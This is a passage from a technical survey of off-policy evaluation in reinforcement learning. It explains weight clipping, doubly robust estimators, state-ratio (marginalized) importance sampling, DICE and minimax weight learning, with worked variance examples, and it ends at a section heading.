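Self-normalization can be combined with per-decision weighting, but the early evidence on the combination conflicts. Precup and colleagues found that self-normalizing whole trajectories worked much better than the basic estimate but that their self-normalized per-decision version did fairly poorly, which surprised them. Jiang and Li, in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-normalized per-decision version as the most practical estimator in the family. They divide each step's weight by the average weight at that step, whereas Precup and colleagues divide by one sum over all episodes and steps. As printed, the older formula returns the average reward per step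 instead of the total when the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, which may explain part of the poor result.

### Capping the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap $C$ with $C$ itself. The mean of the clipped weight is at most 1, so for scores between 0 and 1 the variance of one record is at most $C$, whatever the horizon. The bias follows from rewriting the average in terms of the target policy's episodes:

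$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\min(W, C)\,G\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\min(1,\, C/W)\,G\big].$$

An episode of the target policy counts in full if its weight $W$ is at most the cap $C$, and otherwise counts only as the fraction $C/W$. The estimate is therefore too low whenever scores are positive and some weights exceed the cap.

In the 60/40 example at 500 steps, with a score of 1 and a cap of 1,000, a trajectory's weight exceeds the cap if it has 293 or more A's. About 25% of the target policy's episodes have fewer and count in full, which contributes 0.25 to the mean. The behaviour policy produces 293 or more A's with a probability of about 0.00007, and each such record counts as 1,000, which adds 0.07. The clipped estimate therefore averages 0.32, while the true value is 1. With 10,000 records, clipping reduces the standard error from 180 to 0.12.

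With the same cap, the average is above 0.99 at 100 steps and about 0.03 at 1,000 steps. Keeping the bias to 5% at 500 steps would require a cap of about 15 million, and a standard error of 0.1 would then take roughly 100 million records. That is far fewer than the 33 billion required for the unclipped estimate, but the required cap grows exponentially with the horizon.

Some learning algorithms cap the ratio at every step instead, often at 1. In the example, the factors 1.2 and 0.8 become 1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.9. After 50 steps the average weight is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, so the bias from this clipping compounds with each step.

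Clipping and self-normalization can also make groups look more similar than they are. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) examines covariate balance, a check that the groups being compared have similar characteristics after reweighting. At later steps, the variance of the basic weights was too high to support any conclusion. Both repairs biased the result towards perfect balance in the high-variance settings where the check matters most.

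### Adding a value model

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a value model $\hat Q(s,a)$, a learned prediction of the score still to come from a given state and action. The method came from statistics, and Li had already helped to apply it to one-step decisions. Jiang and Li extended it to many steps with a recursion that starts at the end of a record, with $D_T = 0$, and works backwards:

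$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big), \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s, a).$$

The estimate from one record is $D_0$. At each step, the recursion takes the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the difference between the recorded outcome and that prediction. With $\hat Q = 0$ everywhere, it reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

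To see why the estimate is unbiased, suppose that $D_{t+1}$ has the right mean, which is true at the end of the episode. Averaged over the behaviour policy's choice of action, $\rho_t \hat Q(s_t, a_t)$ equals $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t, a)$. This sum is $\hat V(s_t)$, so the two model terms cancel on average, however wrong the model is. The remaining term, $\rho_t(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1})$, averages to the target policy's true value in $s_t$. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the episode.

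This requires known action probabilities and a value model fitted on other records. Jiang and Li split the records in half, fit a model on each half to evaluate the other, and average the two results. The method is called "doubly robust" because, when the evaluator has to estimate the action ratios too, the estimate converges to the true value if either the estimated ratios or the value model is correct.

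Their Theorem 1 shows what the model does to the variance. Let $Q$ and $V$ be the true values and $\Delta = \hat Q - Q$ the model's error, and let the subscript $t$ mean "given everything before $s_t$". Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_t[D_t] = \mathrm{Var}_t[V(s_t)] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}_t(\rho_t\Delta \mid s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(r_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_t\big[\gamma^2\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}(D_{t+1})\big].$$

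The first term comes from randomness in the state the environment produces, the second from the random choice of action combined with the value model's error, and the third from noise in the reward. The last term contains all the variance from later steps, multiplied by $\rho_t^2$. A perfect value model makes $\Delta$ zero, which removes the second term at every step. The environment's randomness remains, and because the last term applies again at each step, randomness that enters late is multiplied by the squares of all the earlier ratios.

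The 60/40 example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the agent's actions don't affect the score, which is either always 1 or the result of a fair coin that the environment flips at some point in a 500-step episode. The agent can see the result.

| What decides the score | Variance without a model | Variance with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 330 million | 0 |
| Coin flip before the first step | 160 million | 0.25 |
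| Coin flip after step 250 | 160 million | 4,500 |
| Coin flip after the last step | 160 million | 82 million |

If the coin lands before the first step, the estimate is as precise as one from a fresh run. If the coin lands after the last step, the estimate from one record is $0.5 + W(G - 0.5)$, and a perfect model only halves the variance.

A perfect model would also make the records unnecessary, because $\hat V(s_0)$ would already be the answer for each starting state. Now suppose the model is slightly wrong. The score is always 1, but at every step the model rates A too high by 0.01 and B too low by 0.01. Adding up the second term over all steps gives a variance of $0.01^2 \times (1.04^{500} - 1)/0.04$, or about 820,000. A standard error of 0.1 with 10,000 records would require a model error of at most about 0.0001 at 500 steps and 0.000000006 at 1,000 steps. Even in an environment with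 no randomness, the accuracy required of the model increases exponentially with length.

The estimator can work very well over shorter horizons. Jiang and Li tested it on Mountain Car, a standard control problem with deterministic dynamics, using 5,000 records of an agent that acted at random. They made each action last four steps, which shortened the episodes from about 400 steps to 100, because 400 can be too many for importance sampling. The estimator beat the per-decision estimates, with and without self-normalization, in all four comparisons. On a sailing problem with random wind, self-normalized weights did as well as the doubly robust estimator in two of the four comparisons. The difference between the two sets of results fits the theorem, although the value models for the two problems also differed.

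Jiang and Li also proposed a variant that removes the variance from state transitions. In the recursion, it replaces $\hat Q(s_t, a_t)$ with the predicted reward plus the discounted predicted value of the observed next state. The estimate is then biased if the model's transition probabilities are wrong. If they differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total for any state and action, and predicted values never exceed $V_{\max}$ in absolute value, the bias is at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t$. Without discounting, this bound grows in proportion to $T$, which is far better than exponential growth if the environment is easy to model. The variant was the most accurate method in a simulation of charity mailings with 22 steps, where the transition model was almost perfect and the reward model was poor.

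Guo and colleagues concluded that, for long horizons in general, estimators combining weights with a model either keep a high variance or rely entirely on the model and inherit its bias. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* includes doubly robust methods in its warning about methods that don't require a fully observed Markov state.

Sometimes the records contain enough information to evaluate a policy, but trajectory weights don't use it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a simple problem in which the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random. A moderately large set of records should then be enough to evaluate any policy, yet importance sampling still has exponential variance when the target policy is deterministic. With two actions per step, only one record in $2^T$ follows such a policy from start to finish. Every other record gets a weight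 of zero, even if it shows what the target's actions do in many of the states that matter.

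## Weighting states instead of trajectories

In a Markov decision process, a reward depends only on the current state and action, but a trajectory weight also includes the ratio of every earlier action. An evaluator who knows how often each policy visits each state can replace those earlier ratios with a single state ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit the current state. The weight of a reward then has two factors at any step, the state ratio and the current action's ratio. Evaluators usually have to estimate the state ratio, but assuming at first that it is known shows what the method can achieve.

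### Averaging over the routes to a state

Let $d_t^\pi(s)$ be the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $d_t^b(s)$ the same probability for the behaviour policy. The state ratio is $w_t(s) = d_t^\pi(s)/d_t^b(s)$, and the estimate from one record is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, w_t(s_t)\,\rho_t\, r_t.$$

This method is called marginalized importance sampling, because it uses the distribution of states at a single step (a marginal distribution) instead of the distribution of whole trajectories. Lemma 1 of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill connects it to the weights $W_t$ of per-decision importance sampling:

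$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[W_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big] = w_t(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}.$$

To prove this, split $W_t$ into $W_{t-1}\,\rho_t$. Given $s$ and $a$, the ratio $\rho_t$ is a fixed number. The behaviour policy chooses $a$ by looking only at $s$, so $a$ carries no further information about the route. What remains is the average of $W_{t-1}$ over all routes $h$ that lead to $s$:

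$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[W_{t-1} \mid s_t = s\big] = \frac{1}{d_t^b(s)}\sum_{h \to s} p_b(h)\,\frac{p_\pi(h)}{p_b(h)} = \frac{1}{d_t^b(s)}\sum_{h \to s} p_\pi(h) = \frac{d_t^\pi(s)}{d_t^b(s)}.$$

State weighting replaces each trajectory's weight with the average weight of the trajectories that reach the same state and action. The estimate stays unbiased, and the variance of each step's term cannot rise, because averaging only removes variation between those trajectories.

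Suppose the environment in the 60/40 example, with 500 rewards of 1/500 each, has only one state. The state ratio is then 1, so each reward gets a weight of 1.2 or 0.8. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.00009, compared with 13 for per-decision weighting.

### Two agents on a ring

Liu and colleagues, who named the curse of horizon, illustrated the gain from weighting states with an environment whose states form a ring. At each step an agent moves one position clockwise, which earns a reward of 1, or one position anticlockwise, which earns nothing. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the target policy with probability 0.4, so the target's average reward per step is 0.4. The two agents drift in opposite directions, but with an odd number of positions each visits all positions equally often in the long run, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere.

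The weight of a single step is therefore just the action ratio, $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$ for a clockwise move and $0.6/0.4 = 3/2$ for an anticlockwise one. Its mean square is

$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 0.4 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{7}{6},$$

so its variance is 1/6 at any step. (The paper's appendix gives zero, which is a slip.) The mean squared trajectory weight is $(7/6)^T$, or about 5 million at 100 steps.

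For the average reward over 100 steps, the variance of the estimate from one record is about 267,000 with trajectory weights and about 0.001 with state weights. With 10,000 records, the standard errors are 5.2 and 0.0003, respectively, for a true value of 0.4. Liu and colleagues showed that even with self-normalized trajectory weights, the mean squared error for a large number of records grows in proportion to $(7/6)^T$.

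### Variance of order T squared

The ring is an easy case because the two policies visit the states equally often. More generally, suppose that the state ratio never exceeds $U_s$, the action ratio never exceeds $U$, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. A step's weight has mean 1 and is at most $U_s U$, so its mean square is also at most $U_s U$. The square of a sum of $T$ terms is at most $T$ times the sum of their squares, which gives

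$$\mathrm{Var} \le T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_b\big[(w_t\,\rho_t)^2\big] \le U_s U\,T^2.$$

Theorem 6 of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill is a bound of this kind. As printed, it subtracts 1 from each mean square. This cannot be right in general, because it would give zero variance for two identical policies even when the rewards are random. The subtraction does not affect the order of growth.

Their Corollary 4 requires upper bounds only on the long-run state ratio and the action ratio. It also assumes that state probabilities at late steps vary smoothly between neighbouring states, so the long-run bound carries over to individual steps. Under these conditions, the variance is of order $T^2$.

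The total score can be as large as $T$, so this is of the same order as the limit for fresh runs. If the total score is rescaled to have a maximum of 1, the standard error with $n$ records is at most $\sqrt{U_s U/n}$, which does not contain $T$.

No estimator of this type can have a variance below $T^2$ on every problem. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed an environment in which the first action leads to one of two chains of states. Each step earns 1 on the first chain and 0 on the second. The behaviour policy picks a chain at random, the target policy always picks the first, and afterwards the two policies act alike. Each state on the first chain has a ratio of 2, so a record gives an estimate of either $2T$ or 0 with equal probability. The mean is the correct value, $T$, and the variance is $T^2$.

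Requiring the state ratio to be bounded excludes some problems. Suppose the state in the 60/40 example includes a running count of A's. All routes to a given count have the same trajectory weight, so averaging over them changes nothing, and the state ratio also grows exponentially. State weighting helps when routes with very different weights lead to the same state.

### When weighting whole trajectories is more precise

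State weighting cannot raise the variance of any single step's term, but it can raise the variance of the sum of those terms. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved this with three problems of two steps each, in which the behaviour policy chooses between A and B with equal probability and the state ratio is always 1. The variances below are exact and refer to one record.

| Target's probability of A at steps 1 and 2 | What earns a reward of 1 | Whole trajectory | Per decision | State |
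|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | Any action at step 1, B at step 2 | 0.12 | 0.2448 | 0.2 |
| 60%, 40% | B at either step | 0.5424 | 0.4528 | 0.52 |
| 60%, 60% | B at either step | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

The last row is the 60/40 example with two steps and a score equal to the number of B's. Here the expected order is reversed, and state weighting does worst even though the evaluator knows the ratio exactly.

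The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance between the terms. State weighting lowers the variance of each step's term from 0.1728 to 0.16. But under whole-trajectory weighting the two terms have a covariance of −0.0576, so the variance of their sum is $2 \times 0.1728 - 2 \times 0.0576 = 0.2304$. Under state weighting the terms are independent, so their covariance is zero and the variance of their sum is $2 \times 0.16 = 0.32$.

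The covariance is negative because the target policy chooses B less often than the behaviour policy, so records with high scores get low weights. A record with two B's has a score of 2 and a trajectory weight of 0.64, so its weighted score is 1.28. State weighting counts each B as 0.8, which gives the same record 1.6, further from the true value of 0.8.

If the target policy earns more reward than the behaviour policy, high scores tend to come with high weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved that per-decision weighting is at least as precise as whole-trajectory weighting when the weights and the weighted rewards are positively correlated. State weighting is at least as precise as per-decision weighting if it does not increase the covariance between any two steps.

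The advantage of whole-trajectory weighting disappears as the episode gets longer. If the problem in the last row continues for $T$ steps, the variance under state weighting is $0.16\,T$. Whole-trajectory weighting has lower variance up to 10 steps and higher variance after that. At 100 steps, the variance is 16 under state weighting and about 47,000 under whole-trajectory weighting.

### Estimating the state ratios step by step

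An evaluator who does not know the state ratios can estimate them if the environment has few states and the records show which state the agent was in. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, work forward from the start of the episode. The share of records that begin in each state gives the starting distribution. From then on, the estimated distribution at one step gives the next:

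$$\hat d_t^{\pi}(s') = \sum_s \hat d_{t-1}^{\pi}(s)\,\hat P_t(s' \mid s), \qquad \hat P_t(s' \mid s) = \frac{1}{n_{t-1}(s)}\sum_{i:\, s \to s'} \rho_{t-1}^{(i)}.$$

Here $n_{t-1}(s)$ is the number of records in state $s$ at step $t-1$, and the last sum runs over the records that moved from $s$ to $s'$. The estimator averages the rewards in each state in the same way, using only the current action's ratio. It then multiplies each average by $\hat d_t^\pi(s)$ and sums the results over all states and steps.

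Ratios from different steps still multiply, but only after the evaluator has averaged each of them over many records. In the 60/40 example with one state and a reward of 1 at the end, the estimate is a product of 500 averages, each with mean 1 and variance $0.04/n$. Its variance is

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.04}{n}\right)^{500} - 1,$$

or about 0.002 with 10,000 records. The standard error is 0.045, compared with 180 when the evaluator multiplies first and averages afterwards. Knowing the state ratio in advance would reduce it to 0.002.

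Xie and colleagues proved that errors do not snowball in larger environments either. The variance of the estimated state probabilities grows at most linearly with the step. If the average reward for each state and action is between 0 and 1 and the variance of a single reward is at most $\sigma^2$, then

$$\text{mean squared error} \le \frac{4\,U_s U\,(T\sigma^2 + T^3)}{n}.$$

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and possibly infinitely many actions. It requires that the ratios be bounded, that the behaviour policy have some chance of reaching every state the target policy reaches at the same step, and that there be enough records for those states to appear repeatedly. The evaluator must also know the behaviour policy's action probabilities and clip the final estimate to the range of possible scores. With the total rescaled to a maximum of 1, the number of records needed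 for a given precision grows in proportion to $T$.

Computing a separate ratio for each step matters when the state distribution changes during an episode. Xie and colleagues tested an environment in which the agent can enter a state that it never leaves and that gives a reward during the second half of the episode. Both policies eventually stay in that state, so a ratio based on long-run visits does not reflect that one gets there sooner. At 64 steps, the error of the long-run method did not shrink as the number of records $n$ grew, while the error of the step-by-step method fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

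The step-by-step method can also work when the evaluator cannot see some of the states. If the state is visible only at every second step, the evaluator multiplies the two action ratios between one visible state and the next, then starts again from there.

### The best precision that any estimator can reach

Jiang and Li had derived a lower limit on the variance for finite numbers of states and actions. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to general states and actions. Without discounting, and with $V$ as the target's expected remaining score, the limit is

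$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s_0)\big] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_b\Big[(w_t\,\rho_t)^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big)\Big]\right).$$

Statisticians call this an efficiency bound. It applies when the sample is large and the estimator behaves stably under very small changes to the environment. The variance inside the sum measures how much randomness the environment adds at step $t$.

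For estimators that do not assume the Markov property, the limit has the same form, with the trajectory weight $W_t$ in place of $w_t\,\rho_t$. This larger limit applies even if the environment is Markov, because the estimator must also work in environments that are not.

In the 60/40 example with a coin flip after the last step, trajectory weights with a perfect value model left a variance of 82 million per record, which is exactly the limit without the Markov property. The Markov property lowers this limit to $1.04 \times 0.25 = 0.26$.

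Kallus and Uehara also compared how the two limits grow. With bounded ratios and rewards, the Markov limit is at most of order $T^2$. The other limit grows exponentially if the two policies keep differing and the environment keeps adding randomness. The mean squared trajectory weight under the behaviour policy equals the mean trajectory weight under the target policy, which is at least $\exp(L)$. The accumulated divergence $L$ therefore sets a minimum rate of growth here as well. (If the state contains the whole history, the two limits coincide.)

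Moving the average in the Markov limit from the behaviour policy to the target policy removes one factor of $w_t\,\rho_t$ from the square, and the other factor is at most $U_s U$. The remaining variances add up to no more than the variance of the target policy's score. For large samples, the best off-policy estimator therefore needs at most $U_s U$ times as many records as fresh runs to reach the same precision, whatever the length of the episode. On a pass/fail task with $U_s U = 10$, 1,000 records could give at least as much precision as 100 fresh runs.

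Kallus and Uehara's own estimator reaches the limit by combining state ratios with a value model. It is the doubly robust estimator with $w_t\,\rho_t$ in place of the trajectory weight. It reaches the limit if the errors of the estimated ratios and of the value model each shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because the two errors multiply. In large environments, the hard part is learning the ratios that accurately.

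### Removing the extra factor of T

The estimator of Xie and colleagues falls short of the limit by up to a factor of $T$. The excess error comes from the behaviour policy's random choice of actions. In the 60/40 example with a constant score, nothing in the environment is random, so the limit is zero. The records never contain exactly half A's and half B's at each step, though, and this imbalance alone produces the standard error of 0.045.

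Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, removed the excess by counting transitions separately for each action. They estimate $\hat P_t(s' \mid s, a)$ as the share of records that moved to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and then combine the actions using the target policy's known probabilities:

$$\hat P_t^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat P_t(s' \mid s, a).$$

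The estimate no longer changes if the behaviour policy happens to choose A too often. In the example, the error disappears as long as both actions occur at every step. The evaluator does not need to know the behaviour policy's probabilities.

The result is essentially a fitted model of the environment. Yin and Wang proved that the estimate's mean squared error matches the limit for large $n$ and is of order $T^2/n$ once the number of records exceeds a threshold proportional to $T$. In a simulation with two states, two actions and 1,024 records, the estimate's error relative to the true score stayed level as the horizon grew, while the earlier estimator's relative error grew like $\sqrt{T}$.

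The method can even improve on a plain average of fresh runs. When several episodes reach the same state at the same step, it uses what happened afterwards in all of them to predict what follows from that state, whereas a plain average uses each episode's ending only for that episode.

The improvement depends on seeing the same actions repeatedly. With infinitely many possible actions, the records may never contain the same one twice in a given state, so the evaluator cannot count its outcomes. Xie and colleagues conjectured that the extra factor of $T$ is unavoidable in that case, and Yin and Wang left the question open.

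### Precision that hardly depends on length

Yin and Wang allow the environment's transition probabilities to change from step to step, so they must estimate those probabilities separately for each step. If the probabilities stay the same, an evaluator can pool the data from all steps. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a model fitted this way for episodes whose total reward is at most 1. The reward may arrive all at once, so the result covers tasks graded pass or fail at the end.

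Let $d_m$ be the smallest share of the recorded steps that any pair of state and action accounts for. Once $n$ is sufficiently large compared with $1/d_m$, the error is, with high probability, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n\,d_m}},$$

where $\iota$ contains only powers of logarithms of the horizon, the numbers of states and actions, and the permitted probability of failure. Ren and colleagues also proved that no estimator can improve on this by more than such logarithmic factors in every environment. For some pairs of environments, any estimator has more than a one-in-four chance of an error above a constant times $1/\sqrt{n\,d_m}$ in at least one of them.

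Longer episodes give errors in the fitted transition probabilities more chances to affect the result, but they also provide more steps for estimating those probabilities, and the two effects nearly cancel. With 10 states, 4 actions and even coverage, $d_m$ is 1/40. For 10,000 records, $1/\sqrt{n\,d_m}$ is then 0.063 before the logarithmic factor, whether episodes last 100 steps or 10,000.

To prove that errors at different steps do not add up to a power of $T$, Ren and colleagues bound the total variance of the value function along an episode. They do this using the variance of the function's square, then of its fourth power, and so on, until the remaining terms are negligible.

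The number of states still matters, because $d_m$ cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of state-action pairs. An environment with a million states and 10 actions needs more than 10 million records before the guarantee applies, even if the behaviour policy covers every pair equally. If the policy rarely tries some pairs, the requirement is higher.

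## Learning state ratios from records

Counting visits works only if the same states recur in the records. The joint angles of a robot or the text in front of a language model almost never repeat exactly, so an evaluator has to fit a function that predicts the ratio from the features of a state. A fitted ratio can still avoid the exponential variance of trajectory weights, but it may be biased, and more records of the same kind may not correct the bias.

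### Flow into and out of a state

Liu and colleagues start from a balance condition. Take an agent that runs indefinitely, and let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that the target policy spends in state $s$. In the long run, the flow into each state equals the flow out of it:

$$d^\pi(s') = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The records come from the behaviour policy, so write $d^\pi = w\,d^b$ and $\pi = \rho\,b$, where $w$ is the unknown state ratio and $\rho$ the action ratio. Dividing by $d^b(s')$ turns the condition into an average over recorded transitions that arrive in $s'$:

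$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[w(s)\,\rho(a \mid s) - w(s') \,\big|\, s'\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

If the target policy has a single long-run distribution and the behaviour policy visits every state, this fixes $w$ up to a constant factor. Scaling $w$ to average 1 over the records sets that factor. On the ring, 60% of recorded arrivals at any position are clockwise moves with ratio 2/3, and 40% are anticlockwise moves with ratio 3/2. With $w = 1$ everywhere, the first term averages $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$, so the flows balance.

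Checking the condition state by state would take several recorded arrivals at the same $s'$, which is exactly what the evaluator lacks. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the mismatch by a test function $f(s')$ and average over all transitions:

$$L(w, f) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\big(w(s)\,\rho(a \mid s) - w(s')\big)\,f(s')\big], \qquad \min_w \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(w, f)^2.$$

The ratio model assigns a weight to every state. A test function picks out a region or pattern of states and measures how unbalanced the weighted flows are there. The maximization finds the test function with the largest imbalance, and the minimization adjusts the weights to reduce it. Rescaling $w$ to average 1 rules out the useless solution $w = 0$.

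The class $\mathcal{F}$ determines which errors the loss can detect. A constant $f$ detects none, because the total weighted flow always balances. The most useful test function is the target's value function $V$, which here measures how much more total reward the target collects when it starts from $s$ than it does on average. For any $w$ that averages 1, $L(w, V)$ equals the true average reward minus the estimate that $w$ would give with unlimited records. The largest loss over $\mathcal{F}$ therefore bounds the bias whenever $\mathcal{F}$ contains $V$ and $-V$. The evaluator does not know $V$, so in practice $\mathcal{F}$ is a broad class, such as all sufficiently smooth functions under a kernel (a formula for how similar two states are). With a kernel, the maximum can be computed exactly from pairs of recorded transitions, so only $w$ has to be trained.

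### The 2018 horizon experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the ratio method with self-normalized importance sampling on trajectories of different lengths. In one test, a simulated taxi drove on a 5-by-5 grid with 2,000 states, and passengers appeared and disappeared at random so that the task never ended. The target policy came from 1,000 rounds of training, and the behaviour policy mixed it with the policy from round 950. With 200 trajectories and a discount factor of 0.99, importance sampling became less accurate as the trajectories grew longer, while the ratio method became more accurate. Without discounting, the ratio method did almost as well as fresh runs of the target policy.

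The taxi test gave every state its own weight, so it provides little evidence about fitting a ratio model to states that never repeat. Two other tests covered that case. In one, an agent balanced a pendulum with continuous positions and speeds, for 1,000 steps by default, and a neural network supplied the ratio. In the other, an agent controlled traffic lights in the simulator SUMO. The ratio method generally beat importance sampling on the pendulum and consistently did so on the traffic lights. But the taxi and pendulum behaviour policies were built from earlier stages of the target's training or a similar run, so they may have visited much the same states as the target. The method would face a harder test if the two policies had less in common.

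### Records from unknown policies

The 2018 loss contains $\rho$, so the evaluator has to know how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action. Old logs often mix data from several agents whose action probabilities nobody saved. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement by learning the ratio for states and actions together, $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, where $d^D$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the records, whichever policies produced them, and $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of the target policy's visits.

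Their derivation begins with a function $x(s,a)$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[x(s,a)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

For each state and action, this is a parabola with its minimum at $x = d^\pi/d^D$, the ratio we want. The second average requires data from the target policy's visits, and the evaluator has none. Nachum and colleagues substitute $x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where the target policy chooses $a'$. Along a trajectory of the target policy, each subtracted term cancels the next added one, leaving only $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$. The evaluator can estimate this using only starting states and the target policy's choice of first action.

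The first term now contains the square of an average over next states, which single transitions cannot estimate without bias. A second function $\zeta$ removes the square:

$$\min_\nu \max_\zeta\; \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\nu(s',a')\big)\,\zeta(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\zeta(s,a)^2\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

At the solution, $\zeta$ equals the ratio. Action ratios appear nowhere in the objective.

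Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the resulting estimate by a sum of three terms, one each for the limits of the function classes, imperfect optimization and sampling noise. Only the sampling term is certain to shrink as records accumulate, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ transitions. Larger neural networks reduce the function-class term but make the optimization term hard to control. In experiments with neural networks, DualDICE gave stable estimates on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Reacher (moving a robot arm to a point), while an earlier ratio method was too unstable on Reacher to learn anything. Theory leaves open the choice of exponent in the objective, and using 1.5 instead of 2 often gave much smaller errors.

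In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace several successors to a common structure. GenDICE handles problems without discounting and adds a constraint that the weights average 1. GradientDICE provably converges when the functions are linear. The BestDICE paper showed that all of these methods solve the same linear program with different penalties and constraints. SemiDICE, a related method for training policies, yields only the ratio of action probabilities. According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an evaluator has to recover the state ratio separately before using SemiDICE's weights to estimate a score.

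### Combining weights with a value model

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, also learn the ratio for states and actions without knowing the behaviour policy. Writing $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the target's actions, their loss is

$$L(w,f) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\big(\gamma f(s',\pi) - f(s,a)\big)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0,\pi)\big].$$

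This is the balance condition with discounting, and the method is called minimax weight learning. Minimax Q-function learning reverses the roles, fitting a value model $q$ and using candidate weights as the test functions. It looks for a $q$ whose predictions match, on weighted average, the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) extends minimax weight learning to episodes that end, as most agent tasks do.

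An evaluator can also use both models in one estimate of the total discounted score:

$$\hat J = \mathbb{E}\big[q(s_0,\pi)\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)\big(r + \gamma\,q(s',\pi) - q(s,a)\big)\big].$$

Let $w^*$ be the true ratio and $e_q(s,a)$ the average of the inner bracket for a given state and action, which is zero when $q$ is right. With unlimited records, the error is

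$$\hat J - J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(w - w^*)\,e_q\big].$$

(The lemma as printed has the opposite sign.) The estimate is exact if either model is exact; otherwise, its error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights have a root-mean-square error of 0.2, and the value model has a root-mean-square inconsistency of 0.001 per step. The score is then off by at most $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.001 = 0.02$. A value model used alone, with an inconsistency of 0.001 in the same direction everywhere, would be off by 0.1, or 10 percentage points on a pass/fail task.

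The formula still depends on the horizon through the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so for a score with a fixed maximum, doubling the effective horizon halves the per-step error that the evaluator can tolerate. This is much easier to satisfy than the need for an exponentially accurate value model, which trajectory weights can impose.

Uehara and colleagues also showed that the learned weights depend strongly on the test functions. If the only test function is the target's true value function, a constant weight equal to the target's score divided by the behaviour policy's score satisfies the loss, so the estimate is right even though the weights are wrong almost everywhere. A class of test functions that is too small can bias the estimate, but making it too large can bring back the curse of horizon. If the class includes every function of the full history, the learned weights become the products used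 in per-decision importance sampling, which have exponential variance.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) reports that conditioning the state ratio on recent steps can also raise the mean squared error, and that longer histories raise it further. This is a problem for language-model agents because their state, the text so far, contains the whole history.

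### How a narrow interval can miss the answer

In the earlier environment with two chains of states, the behaviour policy picks a chain at random, while the target policy always picks the first, which is the only one with rewards. The true ratio is 2 on the first chain and 0 on the second. If the ratio model uses only features that the chains share, it gives every state a weight of 1. With the score scaled to a maximum of 1, an evaluator with 10,000 long records would then report about 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51, although the right answer is about 1. A million records would make the interval ten times narrower around the same wrong value.

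Poor coverage causes errors even with a flexible model. Chen and colleagues point out that if the two policies' long-run distributions barely overlap, the learned ratio still has a large variance, and clipping or regularization then introduces a bias that can dominate the error. They also warn that long-run ratios can be used to estimate long-run averages but not, in general, the chance of reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps. For a pass/fail task, an evaluator can include progress towards the goal in the state and learn a separate ratio for each step, but must then learn more ratios from the same records.

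### Comparisons from 2019 to 2026

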